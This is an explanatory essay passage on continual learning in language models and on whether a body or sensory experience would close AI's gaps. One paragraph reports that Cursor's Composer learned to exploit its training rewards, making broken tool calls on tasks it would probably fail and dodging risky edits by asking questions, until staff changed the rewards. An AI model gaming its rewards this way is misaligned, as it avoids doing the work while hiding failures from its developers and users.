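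IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* lists three traditional remedies, all of which work in this example. Developers can mix old examples into the new training (replay), penalise changes to weights that mattered for A (here, the first weight), or add capacity for B and train only that (here, the second weight). For a language model, though, replay takes more and more computation, because the stock of old material grows with everything the model learns.

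The brain seems to use something like the third remedy. Transformer explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons with little overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly.

Stability is a network's ability to keep what it knows, and plasticity is its ability to learn new things. A model that never changes is perfectly stable but learns nothing. Larger updates, or updates to more weights, let a model learn faster but put more of its old knowledge at risk. A new method is therefore an improvement only if the model forgets less for the same amount of learning.

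### Writing its own training material

A model learns surprisingly little from a short training run on a single text. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, therefore taught one to write better material for itself. Their system, SEAL, works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and lists things that follow from it.
2. The software briefly trains a copy of the model on the list.
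3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. After trying five lists per passage, the software trains the model to write more lists like the one that helped most.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and tested it on passages it had not practised on.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
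| The passage and its own lists, before step 4 | 39.7% |
| The passage and lists by the larger GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| Its own lists, after step 4 | 47.0% |

After training on 200 passages together, the model still scored 43.8%. But when it learned one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell. SEAL also needs ready-made questions for each practice passage, and testing one list takes 30 to 45 seconds. Most of this testing happens while the model is learning to write good lists.

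### Changing only a few weights

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to keep new facts away from old ones. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token uses a tiny fraction. To store a fact, the software changes only slots that the fact uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses. It scores each slot with a formula from document search:

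```
score = share of this batch's lookups × ln[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]
```

N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, and n is how many of them use the slot. With N = 1,000 and invented figures for two slots:

| | Share of lookups | Reference batches using it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 1% | 900 | 0.001 |
| Slot 2 | 0.5% | 4 | 0.026 |

The fact uses slot 1 twice as much, but so does nearly everything else. The software would rather change slot 2.

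The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, using a batch of paraphrases for each, then tested it on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Training all the weights lowered its score on those questions by 89%, while the sparse method, which changed 500 slots at a time, lowered it by 11%. LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones (an adapter), still lowered it by 71%, since the added weights can affect every answer.

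*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memory layers to models that have already finished pre-training and also reports fast learning with little forgetting. Both papers are mostly about learning facts, but a skill such as editing may not fit into a few hundred memory slots that nothing else uses.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Forgetting also depends on where the training examples come from. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained copies of a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Some copies were trained on supplied answers (supervised fine-tuning) and others by reinforcement learning on their own answers. At the same level of skill on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their other abilities. The same was true of a 7-billion-weight robot-control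 model that learned to pick up a can.

Their explanation is easiest to follow in a smaller experiment, in which a network only had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct. Here are two ways to get 95% right, with invented probabilities:

| Probability of answering | 4 | 8 | An odd digit | Distance from old network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
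| Old network | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | – |
| New network 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| New network 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.81 |

The last column is the KL divergence, the sum of old × ln(old / new) over the possible answers. Reinforcement learning tends to produce the first network, because the old network already answers "4" most often, so most of its rewards come from that answer. Supervised training can produce the second if the training examples happen to answer "8".

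In the digit experiment, this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language model. When the researchers wrote labels to keep the distance as small as possible, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

Sutton argues that nothing in gradient descent favours solutions that also work on other problems. Both methods in these experiments use gradient descent, but one reliably produces solutions that leave other abilities mostly intact. So at least part of the forgetting comes from the choice of training examples.

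Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which many tasks don't supply. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses worked examples instead. A model first answers a question on its own. The software then shows the same model an expert's answer and records which tokens the model now rates as most likely at each point in its original reply. Training moves the model's predictions without the expert's answer towards those it made with it. This stores in the weights what the model learned in context.

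With this method, called SDFT, a 7-billion-weight model learned three skills in sequence (tool use, science questions and medical reasoning) without getting worse at the earlier ones. Under ordinary supervised training, each skill deteriorated once the next began. The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters of 2025, which had happened after its original training ended:

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
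|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training; software supplies the right article | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might be "Which countries needed humanitarian aid that year?" SDFT did almost as well as a model given the article, so for facts like these, a search tool that always found the right page would do as well.

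SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary supervised training and doesn't fully prevent forgetting. The trained model also sometimes began its answers with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text. SDFT did worse than ordinary training on a 3-billion-weight model, but beat it by four points on a 7-billion one and by seven points on a 14-billion one. If that trend continues, the advantage should be larger on frontier models, but the largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

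Later work looks for a better balance between learning and forgetting. *iSDFT* (2026) treats SDFT as the option that most favours new learning, because it trains the model to match its teacher fully, and proposes limiting how far the model moves towards the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a related idea to reinforcement learning and reports less forgetting than GRPO, a standard method, for the same gain.

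### Layers that learn while they read

All these methods train between tasks, but the model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) trains as it reads. It can attend to only the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a training step on how well it predicted them, so its weights absorb some of the earlier text that is now out of reach. Only layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each is paired with a second, fixed layer that protects older knowledge. The developers also trained the starting weights so that these updates would help.

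A version with 3 billion weights predicted text from books slightly better than an ordinary model that could use all 128,000 tokens, and it processed text of that length 2.7 times faster. But it was much worse at exact recall. It found a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary model. Its window of 8,000 tokens covers about 6% of the text, so it probably found the passkey only when it was still within that window.

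The updated weights therefore keep something like the gist and style of a text and lose the details, while a saved log does the reverse. They are closer to an editor's sense of timing than a notes file is, but they reset at the start of the next document, just as they do after each puzzle in test-time training on ARC.

*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) makes similar updates to one existing matrix in each block of a standard model, so developers don't need to design a new network. Google's prototype Hope, from *Nested Learning* (2025), extends an earlier Google memory design called Titans. Some parts of Hope update quickly to handle the immediate context, and others update slowly to capture lasting patterns. IBM's Gabe Goodhart told the company's magazine that Hope doesn't solve forgetting, though spreading updates over several timescales may reduce it.

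### Turning a document into an adapter

A company could also convert a long text into a reusable add-on and attach it when needed. *Cartridges* (2025) does this without changing the model's weights. The model generates and answers questions about a collection of documents, and software trains a compact substitute for the stored context until the model's answers with the substitute match its answers with the full text. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) reports compression of 10 to 100 times.

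That requires a training run for each collection. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) instead trains a second network that reads a document once and directly produces a LoRA adapter for it. An adapter is small because it describes a change to a large matrix with two thin ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096:

```
full matrix:       4,096 × 4,096       =  16.8 million numbers
adapter, rank 16:  2 × 4,096 × 16      =  0.13 million numbers
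```

Until recently nobody had shown this on a model with more than 14 billion weights. In October, *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) showed it on DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. The researchers gave the model documents of up to 4,096 tokens and asked it to predict each token from the ones before it. It was right 84.9% of the time with the adapter and 63.4% without. The adapter therefore removed nearly three-fifths of the errors, but the test measures recall of a text, not skill at using it. The researchers work for Interval, which intends to apply the method commercially.

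An adapter can't cause permanent forgetting, because removing it restores the original model. Adapters also partly address Mowshowitz's worry that what a customer has taught a model is lost when the developer replaces it. If the customer still has the documents, software can generate new adapters from them, and at least 90% of the *Internalizer* network can be reused with another model.

Small add-ons also reduce the cost per user. Providers save money by running many customers' requests through one shared set of weights. Storing a separate copy of a 284-billion-weight model for each of a million users would take 284 petabytes at one byte per weight. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) stores user-specific information in about 32,000 numbers per user, which comes to roughly 64 gigabytes for a million users at two bytes per number. Updating only those numbers steadily improved results for users with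 long histories but helped less for those with short ones.

### No method wins everywhere

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model learned tool use, finance questions and biology in turn, from 500 examples each. SDFT was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels. (This version used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, so it wasn't quite the original method.)

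The same method did badly when facts changed. The researchers used four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to test whether the model could update the altered facts and keep the rest. SDFT's score on the unaltered facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO handled these updates best among the methods that change weights, but it got worse when predicting share prices from company filings, because the rewards were mostly noise. In-place test-time training hardly changed the model's results on any of these tests.

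Methods that rewrite a prompt also lost earlier gains. One of them, GEPA, raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. A system with fixed weights can therefore still lose what it has learned, because software can overwrite useful instructions as easily as training can overwrite weights.

### What companies offer

Cursor, the code editor that Patel used as an example, comes closest to a commercial product that learns in use. Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its Tab feature and collect data for the next training step. One version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

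Cursor now does something similar with Composer, a larger programming model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens of use, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the updated model and releases it. In a trial, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

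Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so the model began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it avoided risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Staff found both problems and changed the rewards. A firm whose private copy learned from a few employees would need someone to watch for similar exploits, and an attacker could supply misleading feedback.

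Composer is one shared model, and Cursor is only exploring versions for particular organisations. Jackson and colleagues say the reward signal is so noisy that training requires large batches, which supports Patel's view that current methods can't learn much from a single company's data. A private adapter for each customer would keep that customer's data out of other customers' answers, but it could learn only from that customer's data.

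OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to offer a general model whose weights change as each customer uses it. The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that no frontier model has this ability. In mid-2026, Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* said that continual learning then consisted of text files and software around the model, and presented nightly weight updates as a vision for the future. The lack of such a model is partly a choice, since Patel says the large companies are betting on learning within the context window instead. Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, and less than a month of the year remains.

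Start-ups are taking the opposite approach. Jessy Lin, lead author of the sparse-memory paper, co-founded Engram. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the company aims to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights.

Testing is another obstacle. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model that keeps updating is no longer the one its developers evaluated. Cursor avoids part of this problem by testing each version before release, but five hours leaves time only for largely automatic checks. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* adds that companies need a way to undo a bad update. It suggests that weight updates will probably catch on first in high-volume work with clear feedback, a description that fits Cursor.

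*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing certification is a bigger drawback of updating a model's weights than the computing time, because safety reviews and test reports refer to one exact set of weights. It proposes a way for a model to learn without changing its released file. But if the model's behaviour changes, the old test results may no longer apply, even though the file is the same.

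### "Cannot" or "not yet"

| Method | What it keeps | For how long | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Facts from passages | Until later updates wear them away | 7 billion weights |
| Sparse memory | Single facts | Through 1,000 facts, with some loss of older knowledge | 1.3 billion |
| SDFT | Skills and facts | Through three skills in sequence | 14 billion (7 billion for the sequence) |
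| End-to-end test-time training | The gist of a text | Until the next document | 3 billion |
| *Internalizer* | One document of up to 4,096 tokens | As long as the adapter is attached | 284 billion |
| Composer | Habits that suit many users | Until later training changes them | Not disclosed |

Language models can learn after training and retain what they learn. One model has learned three skills one after another and kept them, and Cursor retrains a commercial product several times a day. Sutton is probably right that forgetting can be overcome, since several quite different changes to training greatly reduce it.

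However, nobody has shown a large model doing what Patel asks of a video editor. The experiment on a model with 284 billion weights tested recall of short documents, and the best evidence about skills comes from much smaller models and covers only three tasks. Three tasks are also too few to reveal slow damage. If each nightly update erased 0.2% of a model's remaining older abilities, three updates would erase about 0.6%, which a test could easily miss, but a year of updates would erase more than half.

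These experiments only partly answer Patel's objection about data. A model can turn one fact into dozens of paraphrases, and a single company could collect 500 examples of a task. But SDFT needs good worked examples, and its developers leave learning from ordinary conversations to future work. An editor's client is more likely to say that a clip "drags a bit" than to provide a worked example. A model may be able to act on that remark while it is in context, but the experiments don't show that training on a few months of such remarks could make it a better editor.

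## Whether a body or sensory experience would close the gaps

Some critics think better notes and changing weights would still not be enough, because a language model has learned about the world mostly from other people's descriptions of it. A child who learns the word "chair" has already sat on chairs, climbed them and fallen off them. These critics may mean that words have no meaning without a link to things, that the senses supply far more data than text does, or that a learner has to act to find out what causes what. Evidence against one of these arguments may not count against the others.

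### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything to the computer itself, not only to the people who read its output. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) recounts his best-known illustration, a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese can look up a character, find a definition made of more characters, and keep looking those up forever without learning what any of them refers to.

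According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad proposed that perception grounds a basic set of symbols and that people build the rest by combining them, so not every word needs its own link to the world. In his example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse".

He was criticising programs made of explicit symbols and rules, and he hoped that neural networks would help supply the missing link. But text consists of symbols too, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) treats it as ungrounded for the same reason. Harnad agrees. In *Language writ large*, his dialogue with ChatGPT, he argues that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, meaning a connection to things through senses and movement. He also asks why they do so well without it, and suggests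 that regularities in language itself explain some of their coherence.

This argument is about meaning, and a system could lack meaning in Harnad's sense and still solve new problems. The preprint *Language Writ Large* (2024) distinguishes a machine that can converse like a person from one that can also do what a person does in the physical world. To explain why models fail at new tasks, a critic must also claim that ungrounded symbols fail in unfamiliar situations. That is plausible for judging whether milk has gone off, but much less so for number theory, because people can't see or touch prime numbers either. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a model that writes "the third key turns the container" can press the key and see whether the container turns, so its words are linked to something outside the text, though only to a game.

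### How much a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent 12 years at Meta, is the best-known advocate of the argument from data. He gave his estimate in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*:

```
model:  10^13 tokens × 2 bytes                       =  2 × 10^13 bytes
child:  16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds
        × 20 million bytes per second                ≈  1.2 × 10^15 bytes
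```

A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the model's training text. But on these figures, a child's eyes have sent the brain more than fifty times as much data by the age of four.

LeCun has since changed his numbers, saying in 2026 that all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes and that a four-year-old has seen about the same amount, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Assuming the same waking hours as before, the optic nerves would carry about 1.7 million bytes per second, a twelfth of his earlier figure. Other estimates are lower still, at 1 to 10 megabits (about 0.13 to 1.25 million bytes) per second.

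| Assumed rate, bytes per second | Child's visual data by age four | Compared with 2 × 10^13 bytes of text | Compared with 10^14 bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1.2 × 10^15 | 58 times | 12 times |
| 1.7 million | 1 × 10^14 | 5 times | equal |
| 1.25 million | 7 × 10^13 | 3.6 times | 0.7 times |
| 0.125 million | 7 × 10^12 | 0.4 times | 0.07 times |

The comparison can therefore come out in favour of either the child or the model.

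A bigger difficulty is that bytes don't measure useful information. At LeCun's original rate, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes and learns next to nothing, while the sentence "unsupported objects fall" states a general fact about the world in 24 bytes. Lex Fridman, the interviewer, pointed out that language is already highly compressed. LeCun replied that the world is much richer than language can express, and that people solve many physical problems by imagining the result of an action, without words. He accepts that video is redundant but thinks it contains a great deal about how the world works. This is a better argument than his byte comparison because it is about what text leaves out.

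Another problem with the arithmetic is that a child born blind receives none of this visual data, yet, as Patel pointed out, blind people are just as intelligent as everyone else.

### Finding out by dropping things

Watching is often not enough to show what causes what. Suppose a toy has a button and a lever, and in every video someone uses both at once and a light comes on. More videos like these won't show whether the button can turn on the light by itself, but pressing only the button will.

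In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that at about eight months, babies in high chairs systematically throw their toys on the floor and watch them fall. A helium balloon then fascinates them because it doesn't fall. He wants AI systems to have a world model that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. Such a system should try the actions whose results it is least sure of and correct its model when its predictions are wrong. Sutton's argument about experience is closely related, though he puts more weight on rewards.

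LeCun also gives astronomy as a counterexample. Astronomers can't move a planet to see what happens, but they learned to predict the planets' paths very well. A language model can also read about millions of experiments that people have done. It most needs to act when nobody has recorded the relevant experiment, as in a game it has never seen.

### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke underestimated what blind people can learn. He thought that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to sort animals by appearance. They also measured how easily sighted people could put each feature into words.

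| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups (1 = perfect) | Ease of description (higher = easier) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, the easiest feature to describe. If they had simply memorised what sighted people told them, they should have done best on it. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. For example, they infer that a bat has a mammal's skin and a bird's shape. They had learned enough from language to make inferences about things they had never seen, which is a form of generalisation.

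The blind participants in the animal study did miss details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that both groups judged elephants to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. But *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people understand why things have the colours they do, even when the objects are new to them. They know, for instance, that two strawberries are more likely to match in colour than two cars.

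Blind people still have bodies and can feel a cow's skin and hear how far away it is, so these studies show only that a person can do without sight. Language models, which have no body, are a harsher test. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. All three gave more colours to objects that benefit from being colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, than to objects such as an instruction manual. Individual blind people's answers correlated with those of a sighted group at 0.59 on average, and GPT-4's answers correlated with people's at about 0.5. GPT-4 explained its answer about the manual by referring to "most I've seen".

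Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but other researchers believe GPT-4 was also trained on images. *Learning about color from language* avoids this uncertainty by using simpler word vectors, similar to word2vec, that were trained only on text. These vectors predicted which adjectives blind and sighted people associate with which colours, such as "hot" with red. The best vectors were trained on fiction and did better than one of OpenAI's GPT models.

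Text also contains spatial structure. Hauptman and colleagues cite work in which text-only models reconstruct which colours resemble each other and draw the approximate shapes of objects. Cognizant's small ARC solver learned to handle shapes and symmetries from strings of symbols, though with the help of coordinates. The frontier models that play ARC-AGI-3 also have no bodies.

### Smelling a flower

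*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also measured where models' concepts differ from people's, using people's ratings of about 4,442 words. Some ratings had little to do with a particular sense, such as how exciting a word is. Others measured how much people experience a thing by smelling it, or through movements of the arms or legs. The researchers asked four models to rate the same words, and checked whether each model agreed with individual people at least as well as people agreed with one another.

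| Model | General features (7) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

A supporter of embodiment would expect this pattern. The models did worst on movement, which people may rarely describe in words or may learn mainly by moving. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features connected with vision, and the strength of that connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. The figure was 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Xu and colleagues class GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on images, but these models differ from the older ones in other ways too, and outsiders know little about how the companies trained them.

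All four models are now old, and a later experiment suggests that closing the gap does not require a body. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of English words. They compared how the model and people arranged words by similarity, so that "pasta" might be close to "noodles" and far from "roses". Training raised the correlation between the two arrangements from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on English words and also improved on features of movement, although its training had covered only the senses.

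But the ratings used for training came from people with bodies, so the model learned the results of bodily experience second-hand. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about the senses instead, its own ratings hardly improved on many features. If it had gained a general grasp of what things feel like, the training format should have mattered less.

The results of both studies are evidence that text conveys bodily experience poorly, and they matter most for tasks that depend on such experience. Neither study tests whether a model can do anything new. A model that misjudges how strongly people associate a word with using their feet might still plan a route well.

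### Robots in unfamiliar laboratories

If a body were what language models lacked, machines with bodies should handle new situations better. V-JEPA 2, a system that LeCun helped to build at Meta, is a good test because it learned in two stages. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and had the network predict an abstract description of what was missing, so that it didn't have to guess unpredictable details such as the position of every blade of grass.

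They then trained a second network on under 62 hours of video of robot arms, together with a record of how each arm moved. The network learned to predict how a movement would change the scene. To carry out a task, the robot receives a picture of the goal. The software predicts the results of many possible movements and picks the one whose result looks most like the goal. The robot makes that movement, and the process repeats with a new view of the scene.

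The researchers tested this system in two laboratories that were not in its training data and collected no new training data there. They compared it with Octo, which had trained on more than a million recordings of robots and then on the whole of the collection from which V-JEPA 2's 62 hours came. These are the average success rates, with ten trials in each laboratory:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
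|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Octo was trained on far more robot data than V-JEPA 2 and did much worse. The two systems differ in design, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it counts against the idea that bodily experience alone produces generalisation. V-JEPA 2 was trained on about 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data, and both were recordings, so it did not learn from experiments of its own.

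More video didn't guarantee success either. The researchers also adapted Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. In one of the laboratories it never picked up and moved a cup or a box, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. This is a problem for any argument that rests on the quantity of visual data. LeCun could reply that Cosmos learned to produce pictures instead of abstract descriptions, but his argument would then rest on what a system learns to predict.

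V-JEPA 2's abilities were narrow. The researchers tried several camera positions before they found one that worked well. For the pick-and-place tasks, they also gave the robot pictures of the intermediate steps, which may be why it did better at moving a box than at grasping one. The model took 16 seconds to plan each movement. Moving a cup in an unfamiliar room requires generalising to a new place, which is much less demanding than learning an unfamiliar task.

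In his 2026 talk, LeCun cited the lack of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere as proof that AI still doesn't understand the physical world. He has since left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds world models, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### A driverless car at a closed road

Waymo's cars have sensors, act in the physical world and have extensive driving experience. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A person driving 13,500 miles a year, roughly the American average, would need 20,000 years to cover that distance.

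On November 11, 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

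People drive into closed roads too, and without knowing how often, we can't say the cars are worse at closures overall. But a new driver who had never seen a closed freeway would almost certainly understand what a line of patrol cars meant. Critics make a similar complaint about language models, that they are excellent at what their training covered and unreliable in unusual situations. Waymo's cars still have that weakness, even with a body and millions of miles on real roads.

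### Acting without a body

Arguments for embodiment often conflate having a body or physical sensors with being able to act and see what happens. A system can have either without the other.

| | Acts and sees the result | Only observes |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical body or sensors** | Waymo's cars; V-JEPA 2 while controlling a robot | V-JEPA 2 while training on video |
| **Neither** | ARC-AGI-3 players; coding agents; models that check proofs in Lean | A language model during pre-training on text |

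ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to act but not to have a body. The player has to press keys to discover the rules, much as a baby drops toys to find out what happens. GPT-6 Astra learned most levels in fewer actions than the median person. LeCun can accept this result, because he told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which "could be simulated". It is harder to accept for a supporter of Harnad's fuller test, which requires abilities in the physical world.

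The evidence suggests that interaction, rather than a body, is what helps, at least for working out unfamiliar rules. Opus 4.8 played much worse when Zeng and colleagues stopped their software from interrupting the model's plans after a failed prediction. The model could still act and see the results, but it made less use of them. Language models also solved more grid puzzles when software reported which cells they had got wrong. No comparable experiment shows that adding a body makes a model better at unfamiliar, non-physical problems.

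Interaction alone is not enough. The frontier models of March 2026 could press the same keys as Astra but scored below 1%, so a system must also draw the right conclusions from what it sees. Practice at interacting may help with that, as it did slightly when Ning and colleagues trained a Qwen model on puzzle games.

Senses still matter when the task involves sights, sounds or physical contact. Patel's video editor has to see and hear the clips, since a transcript won't show that a pause is too long, but it doesn't need a body. A robot that loads a dishwasher needs more, including knowledge of weight and grip that people rarely write down. Practising in a simulation helps it only as far as the simulated physics is accurate, and a real kitchen can't be reset after the robot drops a plate.
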